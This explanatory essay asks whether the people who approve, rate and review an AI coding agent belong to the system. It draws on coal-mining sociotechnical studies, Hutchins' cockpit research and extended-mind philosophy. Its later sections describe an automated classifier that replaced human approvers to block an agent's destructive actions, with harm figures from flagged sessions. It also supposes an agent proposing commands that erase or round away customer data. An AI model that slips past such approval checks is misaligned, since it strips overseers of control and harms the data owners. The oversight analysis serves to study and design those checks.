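# Are the people who approve, rate and review an AI system part of it? Distributed-cognition and sociotechnical analysis

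## The question, the people and the two research traditions

An AI system in everyday use depends on people as well as software. Some people approve or refuse the actions it proposes, some rate its outputs so that developers can train the model, and some check its work before it takes effect. Whether these people are part of the system is a question about the system boundary, the line between what an analysis counts as the system and what it counts as the environment. Engineers, accident investigators and regulators draw this line in different places. Two research traditions, sociotechnical-systems research and distributed cognition, have long studied work that people and machines do together, and both offer ways to draw the line carefully.

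### A coding agent and the people around it

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a fault in a company's billing software. A coding agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly writes code, runs commands and reads the results until it finishes a task. The agent reads the files and proposes a command that will alter a database table. The program then stops and shows a permission prompt, which asks a person for approval before the agent runs a command or changes a file. An operator reads the prompt and clicks "approve". The agent runs the command and then edits the code. The next day an engineer reads the edited code, asks for one correction and releases the result to customers. Months earlier, people at the firm that built the model compared pairs of model answers and marked the better one. Those marks helped shape the model that proposed the command.

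The person who clicks "approve" is an approving operator, who allows or refuses an AI system's proposed actions while it runs. A reviewing engineer checks an AI system's work, or changes to the system, before they take effect. The people who compared answers are feedback raters. Developers use their judgements of model outputs to train the model. These terms name roles, so in a small firm the same person may approve a command one day and review the code the next. An analyst may have good reason to count that person as part of the system in one role but not in the other.

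In the simplest sense, a system is a set of elements that work together for some purpose. Its environment is everything outside it that affects it or is changed by it. Placing someone in the environment does not imply that they are unimportant, since weather, for example, is part of an aircraft's environment and can cause it to crash.

The feedback raters' contribution is the hardest to see because it reaches the model indirectly. In a common method, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives higher scores to answers that raters would probably prefer. The main model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the main model's parameters (the stored numbers that determine its responses) to make high-scoring answers more likely.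 If raters mostly preferred answers that explained a risky command before proposing it, the model will tend to explain risky commands, including to people the raters never had in mind. Coding models also learn from signals that need no rater, such as whether a program passes its automatic tests, so the ratings are one influence among several. The raters finished their work long before the agent opens the billing files, and that work now affects the agent only through the model's parameters.

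### What depends on the answer

Suppose the company wants to claim that its system rarely damages data. In a trial of 1,000 sessions (the figures are invented), the agent proposes a destructive command in 20 sessions, and the approving operator refuses 19 of the 20. If the operator is part of the system, the system did damage once in 1,000 sessions; if not, it proposed 20 destructive commands and its environment blocked 19. Both descriptions fit the trial, but only the figure of 20 is useful to a customer who plans to switch off the permission prompts.

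If the one command that got through erased customer records, an investigator who draws the system's boundary around the software will find that the program worked as designed. It showed a prompt, received an approval and ran the command. On this view, the cause lies outside the system, in an operator's mistake. An investigator who counts the operator as part of the system has to explain the approval as the system's own behaviour, and will want to know how much of the command the prompt displayed, how many prompts the operator had already answered that hour, and whether a refusal would have delayed the work.

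Claims of autonomy shift in the same way. Suppose the agent's vendor advertises that the agent finished a two-day job "autonomously", but the log records 60 permission prompts and four refusals, and the agent changed its approach after each refusal. If the operator is part of the system, the system finished without outside help, but "autonomous" then describes a team that includes a person. If the operator is part of the environment, the agent had outside help at least four times. A firm that counts the operator as part of the system when it reports damage, but not when it reports autonomy, is describing two different systems under one name.

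### Coal mining and the sociotechnical tradition

Researchers began studying workers and machines as one system in British coal mines after the Second World War. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled a newly nationalised industry in which productivity lagged behind mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 percent. Eric Trist was a founding member of the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups and organisations. Ken Bamforth, who wrote with him, had been a miner.

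Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper concerned the longwall method of coal mining. Under the older hand-got method, a small team dug coal from a short face and did the whole job itself. The longwall method brought in machinery and a much longer face, and split the job over three shifts. Typically one shift cut under the coal and broke it loose, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped the roof, and the last moved the conveyor forward for the next cut. Each shift had to work with whatever the previous one had left, yet no team could see the whole task. *Sociotechnical Systems*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, summarises the consequences the paper reported as poor morale, infighting, blame and resistance. The old teams had coordinated their own work, but supervisors now did this for them, and Trist describes that supervision as coercive.

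Trist and Bamforth worked from observation and interviews. They concluded that a mine needed "a social and a technological whole" (quoted in Guest, Knox and Warhurst, 2022, *Humanizing work in the digital age*). The same machinery allows more than one way of organising the people, so installing it does not settle how the work will go. Trist had seen an alternative in a new seam at Bamforth's old colliery, where groups of miners exchanged roles and shifts with very little supervision, and attendance and output were high. But the regional coal board feared the effect on its authority and objected to any mention of the seam in the paper, so Trist and Bamforth described only the failure when they published in 1951.

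Trist, Higgin and colleagues later provided better evidence for the alternative in *Alternative Work Organizations*. They compared two longwall faces at neighbouring pits, in the same seam and with the same cutting technology and jobs. On one face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own pay arrangement and a single task. On the other, 41 men formed one team, rotated through the jobs and shared their pay equally. By the end of the coal-filling shift, work was behind schedule in 69 percent of cycles on the divided face and 5 percent on the single-team face. Absence was 20.0 percent on the divided face and 8.2 percent on the single-team face. The men on the divided face spent about a third of their time on work outside the main cycle, most of it extra work that one group had created for another.

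Two coal faces are a small sample. Pay and work organisation also changed together, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sharing wages from the effect of sharing tasks. The shared face also had thicker coal and more effective haulage. Guest and colleagues relay a wider criticism that much research of this kind had little data and was hard to generalise from. Still, differences this large are hard to explain by the machines alone. An analyst who counted only the cutters and conveyors as the system would have left out the most likely cause, which is how work and pay were organised.

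This work produced the term sociotechnical system, meaning people, technology and work organisation, which researchers analyse together because each shapes the others. The term includes workers in the system but does not specify where the system ends. Trist distinguished between the primary work system (a group with its equipment, support staff and managers), the whole organisation, and society-wide systems. In the billing case, the approving operator and the reviewing engineer plausibly belong to the primary work system. The feedback raters worked for a different firm and are included only at a wider level. Some definitions are even less clear about the boundary. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* lists "environments" among the components of a sociotechnical system, then discusses in the same passage how the system interacts with its external environment. An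 analyst who adopts such a definition still has to decide where the system ends.

One finding from the 1950s and early 1960s comes closer to the position of an approving operator. In chemical plants and power stations, Tavistock researchers found that automation had changed the worker's job from handling material to watching, interpreting and adjusting. Trist describes this worker as "outside the technology" and, in the same sentence, as a manager of a work system, so a person can be separate from the machine and still be part of the system that does the work.

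### Distributed cognition and the unit of study

Distributed cognition studies thinking as information processing spread over people, tools and records, and takes the whole group as its unit of analysis. Its founders were cognitive scientists who disputed the assumption that thinking happens inside one head. *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) sets out two principles. The first is that researchers should look for a cognitive process wherever its parts work together, whether or not those parts are in one person's head or even in one room. The second is that a wider range of events counts as cognitive, so moving an object or passing a message can be a step in remembering or deciding. Edwin Hutchins found this among pilots and instruments in airline cockpits.

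On this view, the billing repair is a single process. The agent's proposal, the text in the prompt, the operator's reading of it, the click and the log entry are successive steps in deciding whether to alter the table. Hollan and colleagues also argue that an organisation is itself a kind of cognitive architecture, because thinking involves the movement and transformation of information, and the way a group is organised largely determines how information moves through it. A company rule that sends database commands to an operator but lets file edits pass without a prompt would then be part of how the whole arrangement thinks.

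Hollan and colleagues also say that a process may extend over time, so that the products of earlier events change the nature of later ones. Old ratings that alter a current proposal seem to fit this description, which gives the feedback raters at least a claim to be part of the system, even though their work ended before the task began.

The approach does not count everyone as part of the system. Hollan and colleagues allow that the traditional boundary around one individual is sometimes exactly right, and they describe work materials as becoming elements of a cognitive system "from time-to-time", which suggests that membership can come and go. But their criterion for where a process ends, "functional relationships", is too broad. The electricity supplier also stands in a functional relationship to the coding agent, and hardly anyone would call the supplier part of the agent's thinking. The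 criterion needs a further restriction, which has to come from what the analyst is trying to explain.

Sociotechnical researchers therefore study whether people and equipment suit each other, measuring the result in output, absence and satisfaction, while distributed-cognition researchers study how information becomes a decision.

### What the official definitions include

Engineers and regulators have their own definitions. *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, covers how organisations build, run and retire systems of every kind. It lists humans among the possible elements of a system, along with hardware, software, data, procedures and naturally occurring entities. It defines an operator as an individual or organisation that performs the operations of a system. A note adds that an operator, together with knowledge, skills and procedures,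 "can be considered as an element of the system", which permits including the operator but doesn't require it. According to a further note, an operator may perform operations *on* a system or *of* a system, depending on whether the operating instructions are inside the system's boundary. A person who follows the billing company's written rules for approving commands is therefore helping to perform the system's operations if the company treats those rules as part of the system, and is acting on the system from outside if it doesn't.

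The standard also includes enabling systems, a category missing from everyday talk of "inside" and "outside". An enabling system supports the system under study at some stage of its life but does not necessarily contribute directly to its function during operation. A production line is a typical example, and an organisation that collects ratings for training would plausibly be another.

Policy definitions of AI systems start with the machine. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI system as "a machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also begins with "machine-based system" and uses nearly the same wording. The natural reading of both definitions places the approving operator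 outside the system, as a source of input (the click) and a recipient of output (the proposed command), although neither expressly rules out counting a person as part of it. The EU Act deals with people separately, through legal duties of human oversight.

The two definitions conflict less than they appear to, because they serve different purposes. The OECD (2024) says its definition settles what counts as an AI system for the purposes of its own recommendation on AI, a policy document that has to identify the technology it covers. The engineering standard is for people who must make a whole arrangement work, including its operators. One kind of system can also contain the other. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, uses "AI-system" for the machine and "socio-technical system" for the larger whole, and argues that the people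 in that whole should help to explain the AI's behaviour. A careful writer can use both terms, but problems arise when a safety figure for the larger whole appears in a document about the machine.

The definitions therefore leave the analyst to decide whether a particular person is part of the system, which they can do using four tests. Under the substitution test, the analyst asks whether a machine doing the person's job would count as part of the system. Under the information-flow criterion, a person is part of the system if leaving them out loses information the analyst needs to explain what the system does next. Membership depends on who can direct, stop or change whom under the control criterion, and on who must answer for the system's actions under the accountability criterion.

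## Stating the purpose and tracing information through people and machines

Before applying any of the four tests, an analyst needs to write down the question that the boundary is meant to help answer, then follow the information through people and machines, noting each time it changes form. Much of the method for both steps comes from research on aircraft cockpits.

### Writing down the question

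Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out cognitive systems engineering in the early 1980s, when computers were spreading through control rooms and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was still recent. Its basic unit is the joint cognitive system, meaning people and machines treated as a single system that keeps a process under control. A pilot forms such a system only when using an aircraft. According to Baxter's *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, the system's boundary depends on its purpose and on the focus of the analysis.

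The purpose of an arrangement can differ from the purpose of studying it. The billing company's arrangement exists to keep its billing software working. An investigator may want to explain one damaged table, while an auditor may want to know who could have changed customer records at any time last year. Both study the same arrangement, but the auditor has to include people the investigator can ignore.

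The phrase "the system's purpose" is also ambiguous unless the analyst specifies whose purpose is meant. According to Bade (2008), in *Cognitive systems*, Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems* says that a joint system's purpose is in practice often the purpose of the people in it, although an organisation may have purposes of its own. In the billing case, the developer wants the fault repaired, the operator may want to clear a queue of prompts, and the company wants no incidents.

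Hollnagel used air transport to illustrate how an analyst chooses a system's boundary. *Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations* (Harris, 2013) describes Hollnagel's picture as an onion, in which each joint system sits inside a larger one and the boundary depends on what the analyst is studying. A study of whether pilots can read a new display may need to include only the crew and the cockpit. A study of how two aircraft came too close would probably also need to include the air traffic controllers, and a study of why crews fly tired would probably need to include the airline that plans their shifts. The billing case has similar layers, from the model and the program that runs its commands out to the firm that built the model.

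A change in working practice can move these boundaries. Hollnagel (2007), in *Flight decks and free flight*, considered a plan to let crews choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, which had been the controllers' job. He concluded that the boundaries of the joint systems and the demands on control would both change considerably, and that researchers should understand those changes before studying how well pilots perform. A company makes a similar change when it stops requiring approval for every command and lets the agent run most of them without it. An analysis done before the change may no longer describe the system.

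Drawing the system's boundary too tightly causes practical problems. Crew resource management, teamwork training for flight crews, grew partly from the idea that flight attendants should be extra eyes and ears for the two pilots. A Flight Safety Foundation article criticises this as a narrow view that makes the cabin crew "simply an external input" to the joint system, and it lists poor information to cabin crew during emergencies among the problems it found. An analyst who sees attendants only as a source of reports has little reason to ask what they need to know. The same is true of an analyst who sees an approving operator only as a source of clicks.

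### Rules for what to include

Hollnagel and Woods's definition starts from a single cognitive system, which may be a person or an intelligent device. Sanderson (2017) explains in *Understanding Cognitive Work* that the joint system also includes any other cognitive systems, objects or rules that it uses in its work. The billing company's rule about which commands need approval would therefore count as a part, but so would the operator's desk.

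Their book narrows this by asking whether a thing's behaviour matters to the joint system's ability to stay in control, and whether the joint system can effectively control that thing. Whatever meets both conditions belongs inside the system. Something that matters but that the joint system cannot control, such as the weather, belongs to the environment. The analyst may include something controllable but unimportant if that is convenient, and can leave anything that meets neither condition out of the description.

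The approving operator clearly matters to control of the billing repair, but the answer to the second question depends on where the analyst starts. An analyst who starts with the agent will put the operator in the environment, because the agent cannot control the operator. If the analyst starts with the company's engineering operation, the operator is inside the system, because the company can train the operator, set the rules for approval and limit the number of prompts per hour. To apply the rule, the analyst has to take the starting point from the written question.

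The wording of the task matters just as much. *Work with technology* defines a joint system as the combination of people and machines needed for a given task, and calls the decision about how much to include "entirely pragmatic". If the task is "repair the fault", the agent might manage it with the prompts switched off, and the operator would then be unnecessary. But "repair the fault without running an unapproved command" requires an operator. Someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the wording, so the question should be written down before the analysis begins.

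A boundary that depends on purpose is not arbitrary, because some boundaries won't let the analyst answer the question, whether or not any boundary is the true one. A useful question specifies an outcome, a period and the people who will use the answer. For the billing case, the question could be "Why did the agent alter the invoices table on Tuesday afternoon, and what should the company change to prevent a repeat?" The company's engineers will use the answer. The events span one afternoon, but their causes may be older, so the analyst should not exclude the feedback raters just because they finished work months earlier.

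### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

The second step is to trace representational states. A representational state is the form information takes in one medium at one moment, such as a number on a dial or a line in a log. The best-known trace is of the speeds a flight crew needs when landing.

An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight. To fly slowly before landing, the crew extends slats and flaps, movable surfaces on the front and back edges of the wing that give it more lift. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Below that speed the aircraft gets too close to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. The crew cannot extend everything early, because high speed puts heavy loads on the flaps, so they have to make each change near the right speed, during one of the busiest parts of the flight.

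In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins (1995) followed these speeds through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. The crew starts this work 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they still have time. The pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's gross weight from a display (121,600 pounds in Hutchins's example). This pilot then turns to the 122,000-pound card in a booklet of speed cards, usually printed at 2,000-pound intervals, and places the booklet where both pilots can see it.

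The card gives minimum speeds of 227, 177, 155, 152, 142 and 137 knots for six wing settings, from fully retracted to flaps at 40 degrees. It also gives landing speeds of 132 and 128 knots for the last two settings. Each card has a weight and its speeds printed together, so a pilot who finds the card for the right weight can read the speeds without calculating anything.

One pilot reads the speeds aloud, and the other, who is flying, repeats them. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of their own airspeed dial. In Hutchins's example the four bugs are set at 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. The card lists eight speeds, so half of them are not marked on the dial, but the card stays in view and either pilot can look up the rest.

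Ten to fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow. As the needle on the dial nears a bug, the flying pilot calls for the next flap setting. The other pilot checks that the speed is suitable and moves the flap lever. On final approach, each pilot compares the bugs on their own dial with those on the other dial and with the card, and confirms aloud that they are "set and cross-checked".

Hutchins calls this whole process the cockpit's memory, because the crew creates a representational state, saves it and later uses it to organise what they do. He rejects the usual description of speed bugs as memory aids for pilots. Instead of recalling a number, reading the dial and comparing the two, a pilot with speed bugs only has to see whether the needle is close to a marker. The pilot's own memory is no better, but the job demands less of it. Hutchins attributes the memory to the cockpit because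 the cockpit as a whole performs better.

Hutchins could observe most of this without knowing what either pilot was thinking. The weight display, the card, the bugs, the needle and the lever were all visible, and the pilots spoke the speeds aloud. He could not observe their memories, so he assumes that each pilot remembers something of the speeds but says that nobody can know how well or for how long without further evidence. Pilots also have to know what each bug means, since the dial has no labels for the wing settings.

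Some of what he found did not appear in any design document. An orange bug marks the target speed on the final approach, and its base covers about ten knots of the scale. Pilots avoid subtraction by checking whether the needle points to any part of the base, which means the aircraft is within five knots of the target. The designers had chosen that width to make the bug easy to find without hiding more than one large mark on the scale. Hollan and colleagues describe how manufacturers later replaced the dial with a moving digital tape and unintentionally removed features that pilots had relied on.

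Hutchins, a qualified commercial pilot, based the study on more than 100 flights as an observer in airline cockpits, recordings of crews in simulators, operating manuals and interviews. The published account, which he calls "somewhat stylized", follows the official procedure and does not reproduce particular flights. He also never saw a crew fail to set the speeds. The study is therefore good evidence of how the arrangement works when it succeeds, but much weaker evidence of how it fails.

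### Tracing one permission prompt

Suppose that on Tuesday afternoon the agent proposed a command to round every amount in the invoices table to two decimal places. The operator approved it, and the company then found that its tax calculations needed the digits that had been rounded away. The table below traces the information through one plausible design. Products differ in what they display and record, so an analyst would have to check each entry against the real software.

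| Medium | Content | Who transforms it | What is lost | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text supplied to the model | The request, the files read so far and earlier results | The model produces a command and a one-line description | Alternatives that the model did not write out | The session transcript, if the company keeps it |
| Proposed command | An instruction to round every amount | The agent program checks it against the company's rules and builds a prompt | The files and results that led to the command | The command's text in the log |
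| Prompt on the screen | The command, the description and two buttons | The operator reads it and compares it with what they know | Any part that does not fit on the screen | A log entry showing that a prompt appeared |
| Operator's judgement | Whether the command seems safe and fits the request | The operator turns it into a click | Reasons, doubts and how carefully the operator read | None |
| Click | Approve or refuse | The agent program releases or blocks the command | Nothing more | The time, the choice and the operator's account name |
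| Invoices table | Rounded amounts | The database software carries out the command | The original fractions, unless there is a backup | The database's own log |
| Result returned to the model | A message that the command succeeded | The agent program adds it to the text supplied to the model | Who approved the command, and why | The session transcript |

The row for the operator's judgement is the only one with no record. The log can show that the click came four seconds after the prompt appeared, but not whether the operator read the command, recognised it from an earlier session or guessed. An investigator who has only the log will therefore know least about the step the company added for safety.

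The prompt's design contributes to this gap. Hollnagel and Woods, quoted by Bade, warn that offering people a limited number of choices "effectively forces them to behave like automata". An operator who thinks "probably fine, but ask the tax team" has to press one of two buttons. With a comment box, the operator could record some of that doubt in the log, and the model would receive it if the program passed it on.

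A trace also shows how many chances people have to catch a mistake. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins describes a procedure that an airline introduced in the late 1980s after problems with aircraft straying from their assigned altitudes. One pilot enters the new altitude, announces it and keeps pointing at the display until the other pilot reads the figure aloud. Catching an error requires comparing at least two representations of the same thing, and by Hutchins's count the procedure raises the number of opportunities to do this from four to eight. He gives no figure for the errors that crews actually caught.

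The billing prompt gives the operator very little to compare. The command and its description both come from the model, so an error in interpreting the request may make both wrong even though they agree. A better prompt could include the number of invoices affected, taken directly from the database, or a few amounts before and after rounding, so that the operator could check the model's description against a second source.

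The same paper by Hutchins describes a result that no single component could have produced. On some Boeing aircraft, a green arc on the map shows where the aircraft will reach a selected altitude. A pilot who has to reach that altitude before a certain point adjusts the descent until the arc falls short of the point. The computer has no record of the instruction that links the altitude to the point, and the pilot does not work out the rate of descent. In the billing case, the model has the command and the operator may know that the tax team needs the fractions, but the operator can connect the two only by reading the prompt closely enough. An analyst should mark in the trace any place where information is combined this way, since a record of either side alone would not explain the outcome.

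### Logs, observation and interviews

Filling the whole table requires more than one kind of data. Logs record the exact text and the order and time of events in every session. Observation shows what happened around the screen, such as whether the operator opened the database to check, asked a colleague or was answering prompts from three agents at once. Interviews provide reasons and background knowledge, including what the operator expected the command to do. But people who explain a decision after it has gone wrong may remember it differently, so the analyst should compare their accounts with the log.

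Hollnagel and his colleagues at the Risø laboratory in Denmark faced a similar mixture of evidence when they studied incidents at nuclear plants. In their 1981 procedure, which Sanderson describes, the analyst first places reports, recordings and interviews on one timeline, describing events in the terms of the trade without interpreting them. The analyst then classifies each action in more general terms, such as "searches for information" or "checks against a second source", and only afterwards compares several cases to look for patterns. At the billing company, the analyst would line up Tuesday's log with the operator's account before deciding whether the approval was careless.

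Hollan and colleagues acknowledge that observation sometimes can't settle which explanation is right, and they recommend experiments based on what researchers saw in the workplace. The company could replay real prompts to its operators, include the number of affected rows in half of the prompts, and check whether the operators' decisions change. Sanderson stresses that participants in such studies should be qualified people doing realistic work with representative tools. A study of students approving made-up commands would reveal little about how an operator decides near the end of a shift.

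Structured methods help an analyst avoid overlooking parts of the work. One of the best known is DiCoT (Distributed Cognition for Teamwork), which Ann Blandford and Dominic Furniss developed through a study of ambulance dispatch in London. It organises observations into several models of the same workplace. The physical model covers where people sit and what they can see and hear. The information-flow model covers who passes what to whom, by which channel, and where messages pile up. The artefact model covers how the design of a tool or display helps or hinders the work. Later versions add models of social structure and of how the system has changed over time.

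The trace table above is mainly an information-flow model. A physical model of the same prompt might show that it appears behind the operator's other windows, and an artefact model might show that harmless and destructive commands look identical. DiCoT provides places to look and principles for judging what is there, but it does not determine where the system ends.

If control passes back and forth during the work, the analyst may need a different notation. The Joint Control Framework, from Jonas Lundberg and a colleague, describes episodes in which the division of control between people and technical systems may change. It would suit a session in which the agent runs some commands by itself, waits for approval of others and gives control to the operator when a test keeps failing.

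### Criticism of the cockpit study and its use for AI

Eder Henriqson and colleagues' later paper, *How a cockpit calculates its speeds and why errors while doing this are so hard to detect* (2011), looks more closely at the mistakes crews make when calculating speeds. In the MD-80 procedure, a mistake could survive repeated checks. If the pilot opens the booklet to the wrong card, both pilots can set their bugs to the wrong speeds, and the dials will still match the card. Hutchins was aware of this risk and noted that the weight display is only a few inches above the card, so a pilot can easily compare the two weights. Unless someone makes that comparison, having four copies of a number gives little protection, because all four can come from the same wrong card.

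Wolff-Michael Roth, Timothy Mavin and Ian Munro responded to Hutchins's title with *How a cockpit forgets speeds* (2015), which calls for describing joint cognitive systems in terms of movement and change. The concern applies to any trace laid out in rows, such as the billing table. Each row is a snapshot, so the table doesn't show an operator's attention fading over an afternoon of similar prompts. An analyst can partly correct for this by tracing several prompts from different times of day, including some that the operator refused.

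Hutchins's account treats pilots as the ones who act and instruments as media that hold information. *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system*, a study of a DC-9 cockpit, also revises this account, treating aircraft systems and artefacts as agents with functions of their own. This fits the billing case better, because the model and the agent program transform information as much as the operator does. The drawback is that "agent" then covers anything with a function, from a language model to a fuel gauge, so the word no longer helps to distinguish those that decide from those that only pass information on.

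Researchers have also begun to apply distributed cognition to people who supervise AI from a distance. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of ports where people supervise AI systems that schedule ships and cranes. The paper is a research agenda based on scenarios, without measurements, but it identifies two problems that a trace should cover.

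One is old information. A port's AI may keep favouring a crane because of its good record and ignore recent wear. The paper proposes that operators should be able to inspect, question and edit what such a system retains. In the billing case, the agent may keep notes from earlier sessions, and an outdated note saying "amounts are always in whole cents" could have led to Tuesday's command. The trace would then need another row at the top, naming whoever wrote the note.

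The other problem is a lost connection. If the link to the port fails, the AI may have to stop, follow a fixed plan or take over decisions until the operators return. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that the AI should keep a log which operators can review and correct afterwards. While the link is down, the operators add no new information, although they may still be responsible for the port. A diagram of normal operation would not show this, so an analyst should trace the interrupted state separately.

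### What a trace leaves undecided

Distributed cognition gives no special status to the places where information passes between a person and a machine, so they don't by themselves determine the boundary of the system. *Channels and Substrates* (Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher, 2026) treats every boundary between two media as an interface, whether the information passes from a screen to an eye or from a hand to a sheet of paper. By that definition, the billing table contains an interface between every pair of neighbouring rows, and the one at the operator's screen is no more the edge of the system than the one at the database.

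Hutchins has suggested drawing a system's boundary where the interaction between media drops sharply. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, tests this idea against Hutchins's own study of a navigation team on a navy ship. Some of the crew took bearings on landmarks and reported them by telephone to colleagues who plotted the ship's position. The telephone carried only a few figures at a time, so the boundary would split the team. It would also exclude the approving operator, who sends the agent a single yes or no. But the amount of information a connection carries is a poor guide to its importance, since the bearings were essential to the ship's position and a single "no" would have saved the invoices.

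Blomberg also argues that tracing information through a group does not prove that the group itself thinks. A critic can accept every step of the navigation study and still say that only the person at the chart knew where the ship was. But Blomberg sees no problem with following representational states to understand a workplace and the role of technology in it. The billing company can use the trace without deciding whether its engineering department itself thinks.

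But the company cannot determine from the trace alone who is part of the system. If prompts reach the operator through an office chat service, that service carries the information and gets a row in the table, although few people would call its staff part of the billing system. A trainee who reads the prompt over the operator's shoulder receives the same information as the operator but has no say in what happens. The engineer who wrote the rule that made the prompt appear handled no information on Tuesday and has no row, yet without that rule the operator would never have seen the command.

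## The substitution test: would a machine doing the same job count as part of the system?

Under the substitution test, the operator counts as part of the system if and only if a machine doing the same job would. The reasoning comes from a philosophical argument about where a person's mind ends. It became a practical matter in August 2026, when the AI company Anthropic made a machine the default approver in its coding agent.

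### From notebooks to people

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that a person's thinking can include things outside the body. Under their parity principle, something in the world that does a job is part of thinking if we would readily call that job part of thinking when done in the head. In the computer game Tetris, one of their examples, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so the button does work that the imagination would otherwise do.

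Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When Otto looks up a museum's address, the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, and Clark and Chalmers conclude that even before he looked, he believed the museum was at that address. They see no reason in principle why another person, such as a secretary or an accountant, could not play the notebook's part.

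In *Human-Extended Machine Cognition*, Paul Smart, a researcher at the University of Southampton, proposes that people can be components of a machine's cognitive processes, just as a notebook can be a component of Otto's. He sets three conditions. We must be prepared to call the process cognitive. People and machines must realise it together, meaning that it physically consists of what they do. And the machine side must do most of the work of creating and coordinating the loop that brings people in.

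Smart admits that "cognitive" has no agreed definition. He suggests asking whether we would call a process cognitive if it took place in a person's head, although he accepts that this gives no clear answer for machine processes too alien for any brain to carry out. It does give a clear answer for approving commands, because a person who judges alone whether a command is safe and matches a request is plainly thinking. The billing case therefore meets the first condition, and the difficulties lie with the other two.

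### The back-up processor and Galaxy Zoo

For the second condition, Smart imagines a computer that performs some intelligent task by itself. We would count its processors and disks among the things that carry out the task. Suppose a person then takes over one subroutine, working at the same speed as the machine and returning exactly the same outputs. If a back-up processor had taken over instead, we would count it as part of the machinery. The person does the same job, so Smart sees no reason to treat the person differently.

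Smart's real example is Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sort photographs of galaxies by shape. He supposes that image-recognition software has improved enough to replace the volunteers. Sorting galaxies was a cognitive task when people did it, and it is still the same task when software does it. The software must be part of what carries out the task, since nothing else is left to do so. Smart concludes that the volunteers were also part of what carried out the task when they did the sorting.

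Galaxy Zoo supports only the second condition. Smart does not claim that the website's software created and coordinated the work, and one could equally say that astronomers ran the project and used the software to reach volunteers. He uses a bird-identification system instead to show that all three conditions can hold at once.

### A machine takes the approver's job

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several subscription plans would send proposed actions to an automated classifier instead. The classifier is a language model instructed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's working environment. Users who had set a different default kept it. In October Anthropic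 announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans.

An earlier engineering article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes the classifier as "a substitute for a human approver", so using it is very nearly the experiment Smart imagined. The classifier is part of the product in any ordinary sense, because Anthropic supplies it with Claude Code, writes its standard rules and no longer charges subscribers on the affected plans for the extra computing it uses. If so, Smart's argument implies that the person who used to approve the same commands was part of the working system too.

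The conclusion depends on which system the analyst is studying. Anthropic deliberately keeps the classifier separate from the model that proposes the commands. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the model's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. An analyst studying the model alone would therefore put the classifier outside the system. The test would then put the operator outside too, because it can only give the person whatever status the machine already has.

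Whether the checking step is part of the system depends on the written question. If the billing company wants to know why the agent altered the invoices table on Tuesday, it has to explain how the command got permission to run, so the checking step is part of the system whether an operator or a classifier performs it. For a customer who plans to run the model without that check, both the operator and the classifier are outside the system.

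Without such a question, the test can be applied in either direction. Coleman (2011), in *There is no argument that the mind extends*, reverses the parity principle: if we wouldn't call something mental when it happened outside the head, it isn't mental inside the head either. We don't normally regard the contents of a notebook as mental, so by the reversed principle a stored memory isn't mental until the person brings it to mind. Coleman argues that only someone who has already decided whether minds extend has a reason to prefer one version of the principle, so neither version can prove that they do or don't.

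The same reversal works on approvals. Someone who regards a human approver as an outside check on the agent can say that the classifier is also an outside check, one that Anthropic happens to sell in the same package. The change of default doesn't refute this. The test does rule out treating the two differently without giving a reason. A company that counts the classifier's blocks as its system's own good behaviour, but blames a human approver's mistakes on "the user", needs to say what difference between them justifies this.

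### When the person and the machine get different results

Smart's argument assumes that the person and the machine perform identically, but Anthropic changed the default partly because they did not. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a database that a business is using. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of the sessions under the classifier.

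These figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not show how often either arrangement causes harm in ordinary use. The classifier was not yet the default in those months, so the people who turned it on may have been doing different work from those who did not. Still, a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers also favoured the classifier, and we can safely conclude that the two approvers are not interchangeable.

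A difference in results does not necessarily defeat the inference. Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, considers a similar problem with notebooks. People recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, but someone who looks it up in a notebook has no such difficulty. If the parity principle required an outside resource to match the brain in such details, notebooks would always fail. Wheeler replies that the principle was never meant to use the human brain as the standard. We are supposed to imagine the notebook's process, unchanged, taking place inside the head, and ask whether we would then call it cognitive.

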